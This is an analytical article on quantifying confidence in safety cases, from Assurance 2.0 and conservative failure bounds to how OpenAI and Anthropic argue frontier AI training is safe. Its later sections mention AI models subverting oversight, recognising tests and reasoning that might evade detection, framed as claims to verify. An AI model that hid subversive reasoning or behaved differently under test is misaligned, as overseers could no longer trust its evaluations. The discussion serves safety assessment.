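Engineers who use the method first build the safety argument, then search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt some part of it. Any doubt they cannot remove becomes a residual doubt, and someone must assess and explicitly accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can express confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which describes software for checking such arguments.

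Engineers may assign probabilities to an argument's lowest claims and combine them upwards only once the argument is sound. While a defeater remains open, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, however high the probabilities of other claims.

Other methods avoid probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to count doubts instead. A score of 5|8, for example, means that engineers have resolved five of the eight doubts they identified. The score doesn't reflect how serious each doubt is, and engineers may reach 8|8 only because they didn't look for more doubts.

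In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed ways of calculating confidence in such arguments. Proponents had usually supported their method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway showed that these techniques could also give implausible answers, and concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

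### Numbers in a cyber-misuse case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried Assurance 2.0 on an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Developers can test whether a model helps with known kinds of attack, but not with kinds that nobody has invented. For these, the argument relies on noticing a new kind of attack after release and taking the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on three others:

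- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The system goes offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. They also gave probabilities to four supporting statements, which justify the steps of the argument, and combined all seven numbers in two ways. Multiplying them gave 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts (100% minus each probability) gave a total above 100%, so the confidence was 0.

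Only multiplication assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods do. Adding up doubts is the union bound again, so it gives a valid lower limit however the claims are related. The claims may not be independent because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the same team and budget may serve all three tasks. Claims that tend to be true or false together are more likely to all be true than multiplication implies, so 20% may be too low. But confidence in the whole cannot exceed confidence in its weakest part, which is at most 60%. With these inputs, the right answer could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

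The two methods agree more closely when every part is nearly certain. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, both require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult to achieve. The fragment is also only a small piece of a full safety case, and an argument with 70 parts would need about 99.93% confidence in each to reach the same 95%. Reducing doubt about the seven-part fragment to 1 in a million would require reducing doubt about each part to about 1 in 7 million, which is far beyond what anyone can judge about a company's emergency procedures.

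The arithmetic also penalises thoroughness. Suppose an engineer notices that the argument assumes someone is watching the monitors at weekends, and adds that assumption as a claim with 95% confidence. The calculated confidence falls, although the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby allow engineers to adjust the result by hand to compensate, but these adjustments are subjective and make safety cases harder to compare.

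Some doubts cannot be quantified. For example, if monitoring might be too slow, someone has to assess the risk from a novel attack that goes unnoticed for more than a day. But the argument relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee such attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that less depends on predicting the attack.

The input probabilities also need a source. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, a structured way to collect experts' judgements, in which language models simulate the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but does not make them accurate. Since language models tend to share mistakes, agreement among ten simulated experts may be little better as evidence than the opinion of one.

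### From confidence to a usable bound

Barrett and colleagues also discuss a different strategy, in which the developer makes a weaker claim and supports it better. For example, a limit on the probability that damage exceeds some dollar amount may deserve more confidence than the claim that the system poses no cyber risk, which is hard to believe.

Engineers often do something similar informally. An engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands may feel safe in treating 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this habit in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). If an engineer has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most

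x + y − xy.

In the worst case, the failure probability equals the engineer's claimed bound if the engineer is right and 1 if the engineer is wrong. If the engineer is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, the overall worst-case probability is about 1%, which is ten times too high to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. The engineer could support that claim with 99.91% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000.

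Each of the braking car's three components has a bound of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If a reader treats the confidence level as a degree of belief, the formula gives a bound of about 15% on the probability of a violation during the next run.

The formula's worst case is far too pessimistic about sampling error. A component that always failed could not have passed 3,000 tests, and even one that failed on 1% of runs would have had less than a 1 in 10 trillion chance of passing them all. But if every test took place in clear weather, the component could pass them all and still fail on every foggy run. The worst case is therefore a sensible way to treat doubtful assumptions about the tests.

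A developer can limit the effect of doubtful assumptions with a backup claim. This is a weaker claim, with evidence of its own, about how large the risk could be if the main argument is wrong. With 1% doubt about its assumptions, the proved bound of 1 in a billion left a total risk of up to just over 1%. If a second argument shows that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000 even when the first argument fails, the total is at most

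0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The modest second claim improves the bound a thousandfold, and about 3,000 tests of the whole system without a failure might be enough to support it. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the second term, so the developer might do better to shift effort from the proof to the backup.

However, the backup has to hold in exactly the cases where the main argument fails. The table shows how the total changes if there is some doubt that it will and nothing else limits the risk.

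| Chance that the backup fails if the main argument has failed | Limit on the total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Certain | About 1 in 100 |

If the main argument is a proof in a simulator that leaves out black ice, tests in the same simulator don't back it up, because they miss black ice too. Tests on a real winter road would be better. A low speed limit would also help, by making a collision less harmful whatever caused it.

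### What AI developers do now

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines apply to training, not deployment.

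The guidelines are mostly safeguards and rules for making decisions. 卜 describes the main ones in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague who did not help write it looks for flaws and assesses the risk separately in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

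Such a scheme can use numbers. For example, OpenAI recommends thresholds that would block a run if a model recognises tests too often. But a threshold like this is a trigger for action rather than a failure probability to be added to others.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company uses several layers of protection, including isolated computing environments and monitoring, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. OpenAI describes evaluating at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access, rather than multiplying the layers' miss rates, which is tempting with this kind of design. Its safety advisory group may review the decision, overseen by a board committee.

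Outside organisations have also begun to assess OpenAI's models. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about detection could act as a backup, since detection limits the harm if a model turns out to be subversive. But it also supports the claim about internal use, because nobody can report an absence of attempts without a way to notice them. If a model's subversive reasoning were undetectable, both claims would lose their support.

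Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) structures its argument more explicitly, with headings that state claims about misalignment and express most of the likelihoods in words. One claim is that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, two using the rating "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". They draw on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, and the training and alignment assessment of the current models.

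The combined rating is stronger than any of the four ratings beneath it, and whether that is correct depends on how far the evidence overlaps. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each assessment started from even odds. If the four bodies of evidence are independent for an aligned model, and also for a misaligned one, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability just below 2%. If they mostly repeat the same evidence, it stays near 20%. A reader cannot tell from the words "very unlikely" which of these probabilities is meant.

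The report also makes something close to a backup claim, rating catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that means a 60% chance of mitigation, the backup reduces the risk by a factor of only 2.5, so the conclusion depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely. A bound of 1 in a billion for one component would make no difference to an argument of this kind.

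There is no sign that either company rests its conclusion on a composed failure probability. Both rely on reviewers' judgement, with test results as evidence. That evidence also becomes outdated quickly as new models are released. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that by mid-November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

### Are the numbers worth calculating?

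With verbal ratings, two reviewers can agree that a failure is "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other means 30%, and they may never discover that they disagree. If they give numbers instead, they will see the difference. To combine the numbers, they also have to consider which claims depend on each other, which is easy to overlook in a prose argument.

Numbers can help a developer decide what to do next, even if nobody believes their exact values. In the cyber-misuse fragment, if better monitoring raised confidence in detection from 60% to 90%, confidence in the seven-day claim would rise by half under the product method, whatever the other six numbers were. Raising confidence in prompt updates from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth. Barrett and colleagues recommend ranking doubts by their effect on the result, how likely they are to be justified, and how much work they would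 take to settle. They found it hard to produce credible figures but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case.

The same calculation becomes misleading when someone reports 20% as the probability that the claim is true. Changing only the method moved that figure to zero, and the inputs were made up for the example. An executive who sees only the result cannot know this.

Hazards that nobody listed are a greater problem. Suppose a safety case adds up the risks of nine hazards, each 1 in a million, and omits a tenth with a risk of 1 in 1,000. The reported total is more than a hundred times too low, and more careful estimates of the nine will not correct it. Deleting a hazard from the list also lowers the total, which makes the system look safer. A verbal argument can omit the same hazard, but its author does not get a lower risk figure by omitting it.

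People who want to find fault with an argument are more likely to notice what it leaves out. Barrett and colleagues describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. OpenAI's dissenting reports could also help expose omissions if their writers are free to delay a run that the company wants. Anthropic makes completeness a separate claim, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", which at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

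Bloomfield and Rushby would use calculated confidence mainly for less critical systems, and treat its absolute values with caution even there. This excludes the frontier AI cases where people most want a number. When a decision depends on a probability, they recommend stating the probability in the claim and arguing for it explicitly. A composed failure bound, such as "The car violates its braking specification on at most 3 runs in 1,000", fits that advice better than a confidence score for a whole argument because it is a definite claim. A reviewer can ask where the runs came from, which assumptions the bound needs, and what happens when those assumptions fail.
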